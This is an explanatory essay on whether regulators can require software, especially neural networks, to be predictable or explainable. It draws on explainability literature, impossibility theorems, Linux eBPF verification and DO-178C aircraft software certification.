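# Can regulators require software to be predictable or explainable?

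## What it means to require predictable or explainable software

Some rules require software to be predictable, so that people know beforehand what it will do, or explainable, so that they can learn afterwards why it did it. Such requirements arise for flight controls, credit scoring, medical software and chatbots. They are hardest to meet for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers (weights) fitted to data during training, not from rules that a person wrote. A large network is usually a black box, meaning that anyone can observe its inputs and outputs, but nobody can explain in understandable terms how it gets from one to the other.

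Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, argued for requiring software to be explainable in *Instead of restricting AI and algorithms, make them explainable* (2024). Avis had charged him a one-way fee of more than 150% of the rental price, although he had returned the car to the airport where he rented it. The company's agent rejected his appeal and could not explain the decision, and he got the money back only after American Express stepped in. He suspects a software error, probably one that didn't involve AI. He argues that people need explanations to find out that a decision rested on wrong information, to challenge flawed logic, or to learn what to do differently next time.

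Fowler argues that when software uses explicit logic, an engineer can at least in principle explain a decision by examining the source code (the instructions as a programmer wrote them) and the relevant data. Most AI tools do not allow this. Fowler thinks it is reasonable to restrict their use until they do, and he expects this to push developers towards more explainable AI. He would not require a hotel to justify every room price, and he would still let AI suggest options to a person who can defend the final decision without pointing to the computer.

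### A late fee computed two ways

Suppose a library allows three free days, then charges 50 cents for each further day, up to a maximum of $10. With d as the number of days late, a programmer can write the whole rule in one line:

`fee = min(10, max(0, 0.50 × (d − 3)))`

`max` keeps the fee from going below zero, and `min` keeps it from going above $10. A borrower who is eleven days late pays for eight days, or $4.00.

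Now suppose the library trains a small neural network on its old receipts instead. Each neuron multiplies d by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. A final step combines the outputs. Three neurons are enough, and training might end with numbers like these:

`p = max(0, 0.80d + 1.70)`
`q = max(0, 3.95 − 1.30d)`
`r = max(0, 0.41d − 9.45)`
`fee = 0.624p + 0.382q − 1.225r − 2.55`

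| Days late | Fee from the rule | Fee from the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 | $0.02 |
| 3 | $0.00 | $0.03 |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.51 |
| 11 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 24 | $10.00 | $10.01 |
| 60 | $10.00 | $9.90 |
| 4,000 | $10.00 | −$2.11 |

For the first 60 days, the two programs' fees never differ by more than ten cents. Both programs are deterministic, meaning that the same code with the same input and starting state always gives the same output, so an auditor can re-run either one and reproduce its fee to the cent.

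Only the rule can serve as its own explanation. The 3 in it is the grace period, and a manager who wants five free days changes the 3 to a 5. No single number in the network stands for the grace period, the daily rate or the cap, so adding two free days means changing several numbers together or retraining the network. Because it has only three neurons, a patient reader could still work out the rule by algebra. Nobody can do that by hand for a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, which has billions of weights.

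### Reproducing, forecasting and proving

"Predictable" can mean that the output is reproducible, that someone can forecast it without running the code, or that someone can prove a property of it for every input.

Reproducibility is the mildest demand. Joshua Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that engineers can make any system fully reproducible, even one that needs randomness, and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) explain in *Accountable Algorithms* that many programs start their random numbers from the time of day, so a second run gives a different result unless someone has recorded the time as an input. A new version of a software library can also change what the same line of code does. Chatbots raise this problem on a larger scale because their answers to the same question often vary.

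Forecasting is a stricter requirement, because people must be able to work out the result in advance, as a borrower can work out the library's fee before walking in. For AI systems, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) instead proposes anticipating measurable outcomes such as performance or safety, but not necessarily the output itself. It gives the example of six self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of trips. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, while two of the six fail in no simple pattern. Although the success rates are equal, a passenger can plan for failures that depend on fog. The paper also notes that full forecasting may defeat the purpose of generative AI, which people use partly for outputs they could not have come up with themselves.

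Proving that software has a chosen property leaves its other properties open. A lottery shows that software can meet one of the three meanings without meeting another. Nobody should be able to predict who will win a US diversity visa, but Kroll and colleagues describe how the State Department could design its visa lottery so that officials can later prove they followed the announced procedure. They make a similar point about choosing tax returns for audit, where a selection that cheats could predict would be of little use. A law that required only "predictable" software could be read as forbidding both programs.

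### Explanations and the models they describe

"Explainable" has no settled meaning either. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) identifies at least five definitions of "explanation" in the literature on explainable AI, each based on a different philosophical theory.

Regulators have to decide how much an explanation should cover. A local explanation covers one decision, such as "you owe $4.00 because you were eight days past the grace period." A global explanation covers the system's behaviour on all inputs, as the one-line fee formula does. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for applying American AI risk guidance in Canada, calls for both, with plain-language explanations for the people affected and technical ones for reviewers. It calls for more detail when a decision has a greater impact.

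They also have to decide where the explanation comes from. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches every output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that accounts for a black box's output afterwards. The library could give borrowers the one-line rule as a post-hoc explanation of its network. The rule would match the network's fees to within ten cents for two months, but it would be plainly wrong at 4,000 days late, and it would describe a calculation the network never performs. It would lack what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the system computed.

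Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this flaw comes with the method. A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person who receives one cannot tell whether it is right. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A model can reproduce the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them.

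Rudin would require interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and denies that this generally reduces accuracy. A model with three rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data. If that holds widely, banning black boxes would sacrifice little accuracy. But her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and arrest counts. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains for images, and that interpretability is much harder even to define there.

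### Specification, testing and proof

A regulator who wants assurance about a program first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. For the library, the specification might be that the fee never falls below zero or exceeds $10.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. A tester who compares the network with the rule on days 0 to 60, and accepts a difference of ten cents, will pass the network. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that he knew of an exception when the inputs are finite, because someone can try them all. If the library counts every delay longer than 365 days as 365 days, only 366 inputs remain, and testing each one amounts to a proof.

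Few real programs are that small. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software safety for nearly 40 years, cites in a column for Communications of the ACM an estimate that an aircraft collision-avoidance system has 10^40 possible states. Reading the code can also miss flaws. Heartbleed, a common programming error that put most internet users at risk, remained for two years in code that anyone could inspect, and Kroll and colleagues report that the best commercial tools missed it too. This weakens the contrast Fowler draws, because much explicit logic is too long for a person to read.

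Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. The proof is immediate for the one-line rule because `min` and `max` enforce the limits. For the network, algebra shows that the fee drops by about a third of a cent a day from day 24 onwards, so after about nine years the library would owe the borrower money. The attempted proof exposes a fault that 61 days of testing missed. Some programs cannot be verified this way, for mathematical reasons, and a proof covers only what someone thought to specify.

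Leveson thinks the danger lies in this last gap. She writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification would have prevented none of the hundreds she has studied. For example, the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, which flew differently, the rocket exploded. Kroll and colleagues, by contrast, blame a subtle bug for the Therac-25 radiation machine's overdoses, which led to six accidents and three deaths. Leveson responds to such cases that whenever she looks into faulty logic, she finds inadequate requirements behind it.

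Legal rules add another difficulty, because legislators often leave them vague on purpose. Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021) observe in *Regulation and Policy* that tax and social security look the most suitable for exact rules, but even there removing all discretion can defeat the purpose of the scheme.

Australia's large-scale Robodebt scheme checked the income that welfare recipients had to report every fortnight. As Information Age describes, the system took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and automatically raised a debt if the average did not match the reports. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and truthfully report no income while on benefits in the second half. The system would average those earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the thirteen honest reports of no income would look false.

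That calculation was easy to follow, and the software performed it as its designers intended. About 526,000 people received debt notices. A royal commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but there was no change of course until November 2019.

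### Kroll's case against demanding explanations

Kroll would have regulators ask instead why people judged a system fit for its purpose. He considers it a category error to call a system inscrutable, because people build every system for a purpose and have reasons for deciding that it is fit for that purpose. A regulator can demand to see those reasons and ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and how they know the system meets its goals in practice. Safety engineers already write assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. A lender's model that judged applicants by their clothes should fail such a review, however well clothes track income, because dressing well does not make anyone creditworthy.

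When design records are missing or secret, Kroll would measure inputs, outputs and outcomes. He credits ProPublica with discovering that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as others. Rudin faults this investigation as an explanation of COMPAS, but it succeeded as an audit without anyone examining the software's internal workings. Explanations of single decisions would not have revealed the disparity, which is one reason Kroll rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy.

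Robodebt supports Kroll's argument, because its mechanism was known and the useful question was whether a yearly average can measure fortnightly income. The Avis bill is harder for his argument to handle, because Fowler could have had good evidence about the billing system as a whole and still not known whether his own charge was one of its mistakes. Kroll also concedes that methods for testing machine-learning systems from the inside are far from settled, and that what counts as responsible enough behaviour by a developer is "almost entirely unexplored". A regulator who adopted his approach in 2018 would have had to invent much of the standard.

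### What each demand would exclude

In 2018 a House of Lords committee took a position close to Fowler's. It held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, even if that delayed the use of deep neural networks. The UK Government replied in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) that many of the most important medical uses, including diagnostics, would rely on those networks, and that too much emphasis on transparency could deny patients part of their care.

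The size of that loss depends on which demand a regulator makes. Requiring reproducible outputs takes some engineering and record-keeping. Requiring proof shuts out any program whose specification nobody can write, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* counts general-purpose AI among those. Accepting only interpretable models loses little if Rudin is right about the task at hand, but a great deal if the task is reading X-rays. Requiring post-hoc explanations excludes almost no software, though people may learn little that is true from them. The economic question for each demand is what useful software it would keep out of use, and whether the protection is worth that loss.

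## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Theorems about computation show that a few demands on software are impossible to meet, not just expensive. These demands are narrower than the theorems' names suggest, but critics of explainability rules have used the theorems to argue that regulators are asking for the impossible.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program `halts(p, x)` could always correctly determine whether program p stops on input x. A programmer could then write `contrary`, which takes the code of a program p and runs `halts(p, p)`, then loops forever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. When `contrary` runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what `halts` predicts. Whichever result `halts` returns is therefore wrong,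 so `halts` cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to almost any question about what a program does. His theorem covers every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, such as "never charges more than $10". No checker can read the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether the program has such a property.

The proof turns such a checker into a solution of Turing's problem. Take any program p and input x, and write a new library program:

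`run p on x and ignore the result; then charge $11`

If p stops on x, the new program charges every borrower $11 and breaks the limit. If p never stops, the new program never charges anyone, so it keeps the limit. A checker that could always tell whether a program keeps the $10 limit could therefore also tell whether p stops on x, which Turing showed no program can do for every p and x. For any other property, the programmer first works out whether a program that never produces a result has it. If it does, the new program's last step should imitate a program that lacks the property, and if it doesn't, the last step should imitate one that has it.

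Rice's theorem rules out a single checking method that works for all programs, but anyone can still prove that the one-line fee rule never charges more than $10. The theorem also assumes that programs may run for an unlimited time. A neural network that turns a fixed set of numbers into a score always finishes after the same number of steps, so a checker can in principle determine whether the score ever passes a limit. In practice this may take too long, because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Rice's theorem applies again to an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs.

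The theorem means that no checker can be right about every program, but a regulator can use one that approves a program only after finding a proof that it meets the requirement. Such a checker will reject some good programs. The regulator can also leave finding the proof to the developer. That may take ingenuity, but checking the proof only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones.

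### The safe programs that Linux rejects

The Linux operating system applies a rule of this kind to programs that users want to run inside its kernel, the core that controls memory and devices. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes the mechanism, eBPF, which lets people add functions to a running kernel without replacing it. Before a program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier must establish that the program uses only memory it is allowed to use and that it stops on every input. Turing's result means that no method can determine whether a program stops for all programs, so the kernel rejects any program that the verifier cannot follow to its end.

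The verifier works in two steps, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*. It first checks the program's structure, for example for instructions that can never run. It then follows every possible path from the first instruction, simulating each instruction and recording what kind of value each storage slot could hold. Checking loops takes a lot of this work. According to eBPF Docs, a 20-instruction loop with a few branches that may repeat 100 times counts as a few thousand instructions. The verifier stops at one million instructions. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) notes that most programs never come near that limit, though some advanced projects have to keep adjusting their code to stay within it.

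The verifier rejects some safe programs, even short ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte area of memory. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and may be at most 800 − u bytes long, so it always fits. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. It adds the two maximums, gets 1,600, and rejects the program, even though a record that starts at byte 800 must have a length of 0.

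Developers spend time working around these rejections. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) lists 72 changes that programmers made to popular eBPF projects to get safe code past the verifier. In 27 of them, they split up or simplified a large program. The developers of BMC, which speeds up a widely used data cache, had to split their code into seven programs. The cause can also lie outside the programmer's code. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct program of a few lines that reads a number and adds one. It fails because the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, produced a version in which the verifier treated a memory address as an ordinary number.

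The kernel could reject fewer safe programs if users supplied the missing proofs. In the kernel proposal *bpf* (Hao Sun, 2025), the verifier pauses when it cannot show that a program is safe and outputs the exact condition that must be proved. Software outside the kernel then looks for a proof, and the kernel only checks it. The proof-finding software has more than 500,000 lines, but nobody has to trust it, because a checker of about 5,000 lines rejects any faulty step. The kernel could then accept 403 of 512 previously rejected programs. For the program with two records, the proof takes 33 steps and 852 bytes, and its central step cancels u against −u.

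That arrangement depends on the checker, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker. It accepted some proof steps without checking them and applied some false rules of arithmetic. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get the kernel to accept an unsafe program. They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Keel runs 1.3 times as fast as the original. People still have to trust other parts, including the compiler and the verifier code that states what needs proving.

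eBPF shows regulators that a "no proof, no entry" rule can work for software in everyday use, and that the burden it imposes depends heavily on how good the proof methods are. The rule works here because its specification is short and the same for everyone. The specification covers only memory access and whether the program stops, so a program that passes can still do its job badly.

### Computational irreducibility

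A regulator might settle for forecasts instead of proofs, and some forecasts take far less work than running the process itself. For example, dividing a million by 60 leaves a remainder of 40, which is enough to work out where a clock's second hand will be after a million ticks. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut and the only way to learn the result is to go through the steps. His best-known candidate is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells by setting each cell's next colour based only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on one line, yet from a single black cell it produces a pattern that looks random. Computer scientists have proved a similar general result, the time hierarchy theorem, under which some problems that a program can solve in a given number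 of steps have no substantially faster solution.

In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, AI policy writer Dean Ball uses this idea to argue against explainability rules. He was responding to a US Senate roadmap, which suggested that opaque AI may be unacceptable where the law requires people to understand an automated system. Ball argues that developers grow neural networks more than they design them. Training selects whatever works, whether or not a person could follow the steps. A network also has to store more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. He quotes Wolfram's view that forcing machine learning to stay understandable would prevent it from using irreducible processes, and probably from achieving its successes. If Wolfram is right, Ball writes, there is a trade-off between a network's power and its interpretability, and rules premised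 on perfect explainability will age badly.

The warning about perfect explainability is reasonable, but Ball concludes more from irreducibility than it supports. Irreducibility rules out predicting a system's output with less computation than running it. A regulator with access to the software can run it, and most networks produce an output in seconds, but nobody can run it on every input.

Even an irreducible process can have properties that are easy to prove. Suppose the library replaced its formula with a black box B whose output nobody could forecast, but charged

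`fee = min(10, max(0, B(d)))`

Borrowers could not work out their fees in advance, but they could be certain they would never pay more than $10, provided B always produces a number.

Ball also gives no proof that any particular network is irreducible. The trade-off does not hold for every task, as Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS shows. Ball expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable". He then suggests that something must be unpredictable to be intelligent, but this does not follow from irreducibility. A good doctor's diagnosis of a broken wrist is both intelligent and easy to predict.

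### Rao's theorems on short explanations

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) is about explanations rather than forecasts. Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. The Kolmogorov complexity of f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. Rao counts an explanation as interpretable if K(g) is at most some limit k, which represents how much a person can take in.

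K(f) depends on what a system does, not on how large it is. A network with a million neurons that computed the late fee exactly would have a tiny K(f), because the one-line rule computes the same function.

Rao's main theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the system must differ from it on at least one input. Let f be the system, g the explanation, and K(f) the length of the shortest program that computes f. Suppose K(g) is less than K(f), but g agrees with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, which is impossible because it is shorter than the shortest program for f. The theorem makes Rudin's point about perfectly faithful explanations precise.

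Rao derives from this what he calls a regulatory impossibility theorem. He argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. He reasons that a model with unrestricted capabilities can have a K(f) far above any human limit k, so every interpretable explanation of it must contain some error. He says this error stops being negligible as the gap between K(f) and k grows.

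The last step does not follow. Rao's bound for this step is the smallest amount by which any single output could be wrong, which does not depend on K(f). If the library charges in whole cents, the bound is one cent. If a lender's model answers only yes or no, the bound means the explanation gets at least one possible applicant wrong, perhaps out of billions.

A very complex rule can have a simple explanation with little error. Suppose the library tosses a coin for each delay from 0 to 999,999 days, records the results in a table, and adds one cent to the fee wherever the coin came up heads. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than a million bits can reproduce that table, so K(f) is about a million bits. The original one-line rule still gives each of these fees to within a cent. With a billion tosses, K(f) would be about a thousand times larger, and the maximum error would still be one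 cent.

Rao has a better argument for a weaker claim, that some systems have no good short explanation. He considers functions that assign a random yes or no to every combination of yes-or-no inputs. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, so writing down such a function takes about a million bits. Almost certainly, every explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits gets at least a quarter of the combinations wrong. (Rao states this for explanations nearly as long as the function itself, but his proof works only up to about 18% of that length.) A regulator therefore can't get a short and accurate explanation of every conceivable system. But random functions have no capabilities worth protecting. Useful systems work because their subject has patterns, and people have to try explaining a given system to find out how much of it a short explanation can capture.

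The number of inputs matters for a similar reason. For a function whose output changes gradually, Rao builds an explanation by dividing the range of possible inputs into small boxes and listing one output for each box. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and the output never changes faster than the inputs do. With two inputs, 64 boxes keep the error below 0.1. With 20 inputs, the same method needs more than 10^27 boxes. Some functions may need a list of that sort, but many do not. For example, the average of 20 numbers can be described in one line.

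Single decisions are much easier to explain. The library's fee never rises by more than 50 cents a day, so "about $4.00" is correct to within 50 cents for anyone who is 10 to 12 days late, whatever happens at 4,000 days. Rao concludes that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the function's steepness and the size of the area covered, relative to the error allowed. His proof holds when the area is small enough for a single value to cover it. For larger areas, he divides the space into many regions but doesn't count the length added by storing a value for each. A safer result of his is that, for any given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one, because a global explanation also works locally.

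The same example shows a limit of Rao's definition. The definition counts "about $4.00" as an explanation because it predicts the output, but a borrower who asks why would not consider it one.

### Suzuki and Wang's quadrilemma

Chatbots usually choose each word at random, using probabilities calculated by the network. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a limit that also covers these systems in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. The limit relates three quantities, which are easiest to compare in bits.

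Log-perplexity measures how poorly the system predicts the right output. If the system gives the right output y a probability of Q(y|x) for the input x, the log-perplexity is −log₂ Q(y|x). A probability of one in eight gives 3 bits, and certainty gives 0. A completely faithful explanation is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone wants. The conditional complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it is given x. On average over the questions and right answers that the system meets,

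`log-perplexity + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c`

where E is the length of the explanation in bits and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI system.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Since the explanation gives every probability, a standard code can represent likely outputs with few bits and unlikely ones with many, using about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits for y. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct y, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest program that produces y. Suzuki and Wang call the result a quadrilemma because four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the system performs well, the explanation is short enough to interpret, and the explanation is completely faithful.

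The table shows how strong this is. It leaves out the constant c and counts 7 bits per character of explanation. The figures for the ordinary answer are illustrative assumptions.

| Output | Complexity | Log-perplexity | Minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new coin tosses | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 characters |
| An ordinary answer of 1,000 characters | 2,000 bits | 1,500 bits | 69 characters |
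| 1,000 patternless characters, recited perfectly | 7,000 bits | 0 bits | 997 characters |

The inequality requires nothing for the coin tosses, which is correct because "heads or tails, each with probability one half" is a completely faithful explanation. The inequality matters when the right output is fixed but has no pattern, so a system can only get it right by storing it.

The last row is close to the highest bound the inequality can give for an output of that length. A program can always produce a text by containing it word for word, so an output's complexity can hardly exceed its length. For a single question, the theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, and people can read explanations of that length. Even this may overstate the bound, because the constant c in Suzuki and Wang's proof is negative and includes three times the length of the program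 that interprets the explanation. A 1,000-byte program would subtract 24,000 bits, more than any of the complexities in the table.

The argument that explanations would be unreadable compares the length of a model's weights with the amount a person can read. The weights are a completely faithful explanation of the model. A small language model has 7 billion of them, which come to 56 billion bits at 8 bits each, while a person who read day and night for a year would get through about 4 billion bits. The weights are therefore too long to read, but this does not rule out a shorter explanation that is also completely faithful.

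The inequality constrains global explanations more, because a long list of questions can count as one input. Suppose a model has memorised a telephone directory with a million random seven-digit numbers and reproduces each of them correctly. The numbers contain about 23 million bits, so a completely faithful explanation of the model needs at least about 3.3 million characters and in effect has to include the directory. A complete, short and faithful explanation is also impossible for a model that stores millions of unrelated facts. But hardly anyone who asks how the directory model works wants the numbers, and "It looks up the name and reads out the number stored with it" answers their question even though it leaves out nearly all the information.

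Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. Their theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and they leave limits on nearly faithful explanations to future work. An explanation that matched a system in 99.9% of cases could be short without contradicting anything they prove.

### Demands that remain possible

A law that required a complete, short and exactly faithful explanation of every AI system would be impossible to obey for many of the most capable ones. Regulators have to give up one of the three qualities or keep those systems off the market. They could accept a very long explanation and ask for the system's weights, which would help specialists and almost nobody else. They could accept an incomplete explanation that covers only single decisions or one part of the system's behaviour. Or they could accept an inexact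 explanation with a stated amount of error.

Rao recommends that rules specify both how complex an explanation may be and how much error it may contain. A regulator cannot calculate in advance which combinations of these limits are achievable, because no program can compute K(f) for every f. A developer can show that the limits are achievable for a particular system by producing an explanation that meets them. The regulator then has to measure the explanation's error. If the explanation correctly predicts the system's output in all of 300 cases drawn at random from real use, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such cases.

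Testing a random sample of inputs reveals little about rare ones. If a harm must never happen, the regulator can require a proof that rules out that specific harm. A developer who cannot prove this about a network may still be able to prove it about a simple limit on the network's output, like the library's $10 cap.

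## Aircraft software under DO-178C

Civil aviation has the longest-running rules meant to make software predictable. They date from 1982, when an industry committee published DO-178, guidelines for showing that an aircraft's software does what its requirements state. The current version, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to get software approved. Manufacturers may propose another way, but those that choose DO-178C must meet every objective that applies to their software. Its predecessor, DO-178B, was the main route to approval for about two decades, according to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*.

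### From hazards to code

The FAA certifies whole aircraft and engines, never software alone. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that many dangers come from unexpected interactions between systems that seemed separate. Engineers therefore start with the aircraft and ask what would happen if each function, such as moving fuel between tanks, stopped, went wrong or ran when it shouldn't. The worst outcome determines the software's level, from A to E.

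The table gives Rushby's count of the objectives at each level of DO-178B. The last column comes from a NASA guide, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 66 | Each condition's effect on its decision |
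| B | Hazardous: the crew may be unable to cope | 65 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Major | 57 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

DO-178C raised the numbers for the top three levels to 71, 69 and 62, according to Rapita Systems' *Discover DO-178C testing*.

The developer first writes requirements for what the software must do, then breaks them down until they are detailed enough to program from. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement. People outside the development team must do some of the checks.

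Testers must derive their tests from the requirements. Someone who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it does as correct, and cannot notice a requirement the programmer forgot. Engineers first run these tests, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

A person should be able to predict the behaviour of software developed under DO-178C from its requirements, with tests and reviews as evidence. A supplement to the standard allows formal verification for part of this work, although very few programs have a full proof like the one for seL4, an operating-system kernel.

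### A decision with three inputs

After landing, an airliner raises panels on its wings, called spoilers, to destroy lift and help the brakes grip. Raising them fully at the wrong moment in the air could be disastrous, so the software must first establish that the aircraft has landed. A simplified version of the rule on the Airbus A320 is:

`deploy = (weight or spin) and idle`

Here `weight` is true when both main landing-gear legs carry the aircraft's weight, `spin` is true when the wheels are turning fast, and `idle` is true when the pilot has reduced the engines to idle.

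Suppose the programmer types `and` instead of `or`, so that the spoilers need both weight and spinning wheels. At level C, one test with all three conditions true is enough to run the statement. Level B also requires a test in which the decision comes out false. If the tester makes all three conditions false, the faulty program passes both tests.

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For each condition, the tests must show that it can change the result on its own. Four tests do this:

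| Test | `weight` | `spin` | `idle` | `deploy` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `weight`, tests 2 and 3 only in `spin`, and tests 1 and 4 only in `idle`. The result changes each time. The faulty program fails test 1, because weight without spinning wheels no longer raises the spoilers.

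MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2^n. The difference is small here, four tests instead of eight, but some aircraft software contains much longer decisions. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of about 20,000 decisions in five level A systems. More than 80% had only one condition, but two had at least 36. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

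None of these tests can reveal that the rule itself is wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw with one side touching down before the other. For about nine seconds the landing gear did not carry enough weight on both sides and the wheels did not turn fast enough, so the spoilers stayed down, which is the correct result under Test 2. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

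Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, cites the Warsaw accident as typical of computer-related incidents with commercial aircraft. In most of them, he writes, the software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in a situation nobody had foreseen. Rushby likewise attributes essentially all failures of flight software to bad requirements and none to programming errors, which agrees with Leveson's finding about software accidents in general.

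### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of a type. In FAA guidance, this means about one failure per billion flight hours. Rushby shows how such a number could be derived from a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures. To expect none of them in 10 million hours, each must be limited to about one occurrence per billion hours.

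*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, shows that testing cannot confirm such a rate. In their model, software receives a steady stream of inputs, each with the same tiny chance of triggering a fault. If failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that software failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

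`e^(−λT) = 0.05`
`T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ`

For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, T is about three billion hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that long, with no failures and no changes to the software. The same arithmetic gives the rule that 300 correct predictions with no errors support an error rate below 1%.

Butler and Finelli also reject the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For a program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

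The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are unrelated, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But different teams tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

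DO-178C does not try to measure the failure rate. It requires more evidence of correctness at the higher levels, and Rushby points out that nobody had properly explained how this evidence leads to fewer failures per hour. He suggests thinking of it as raising the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure:

`P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)`

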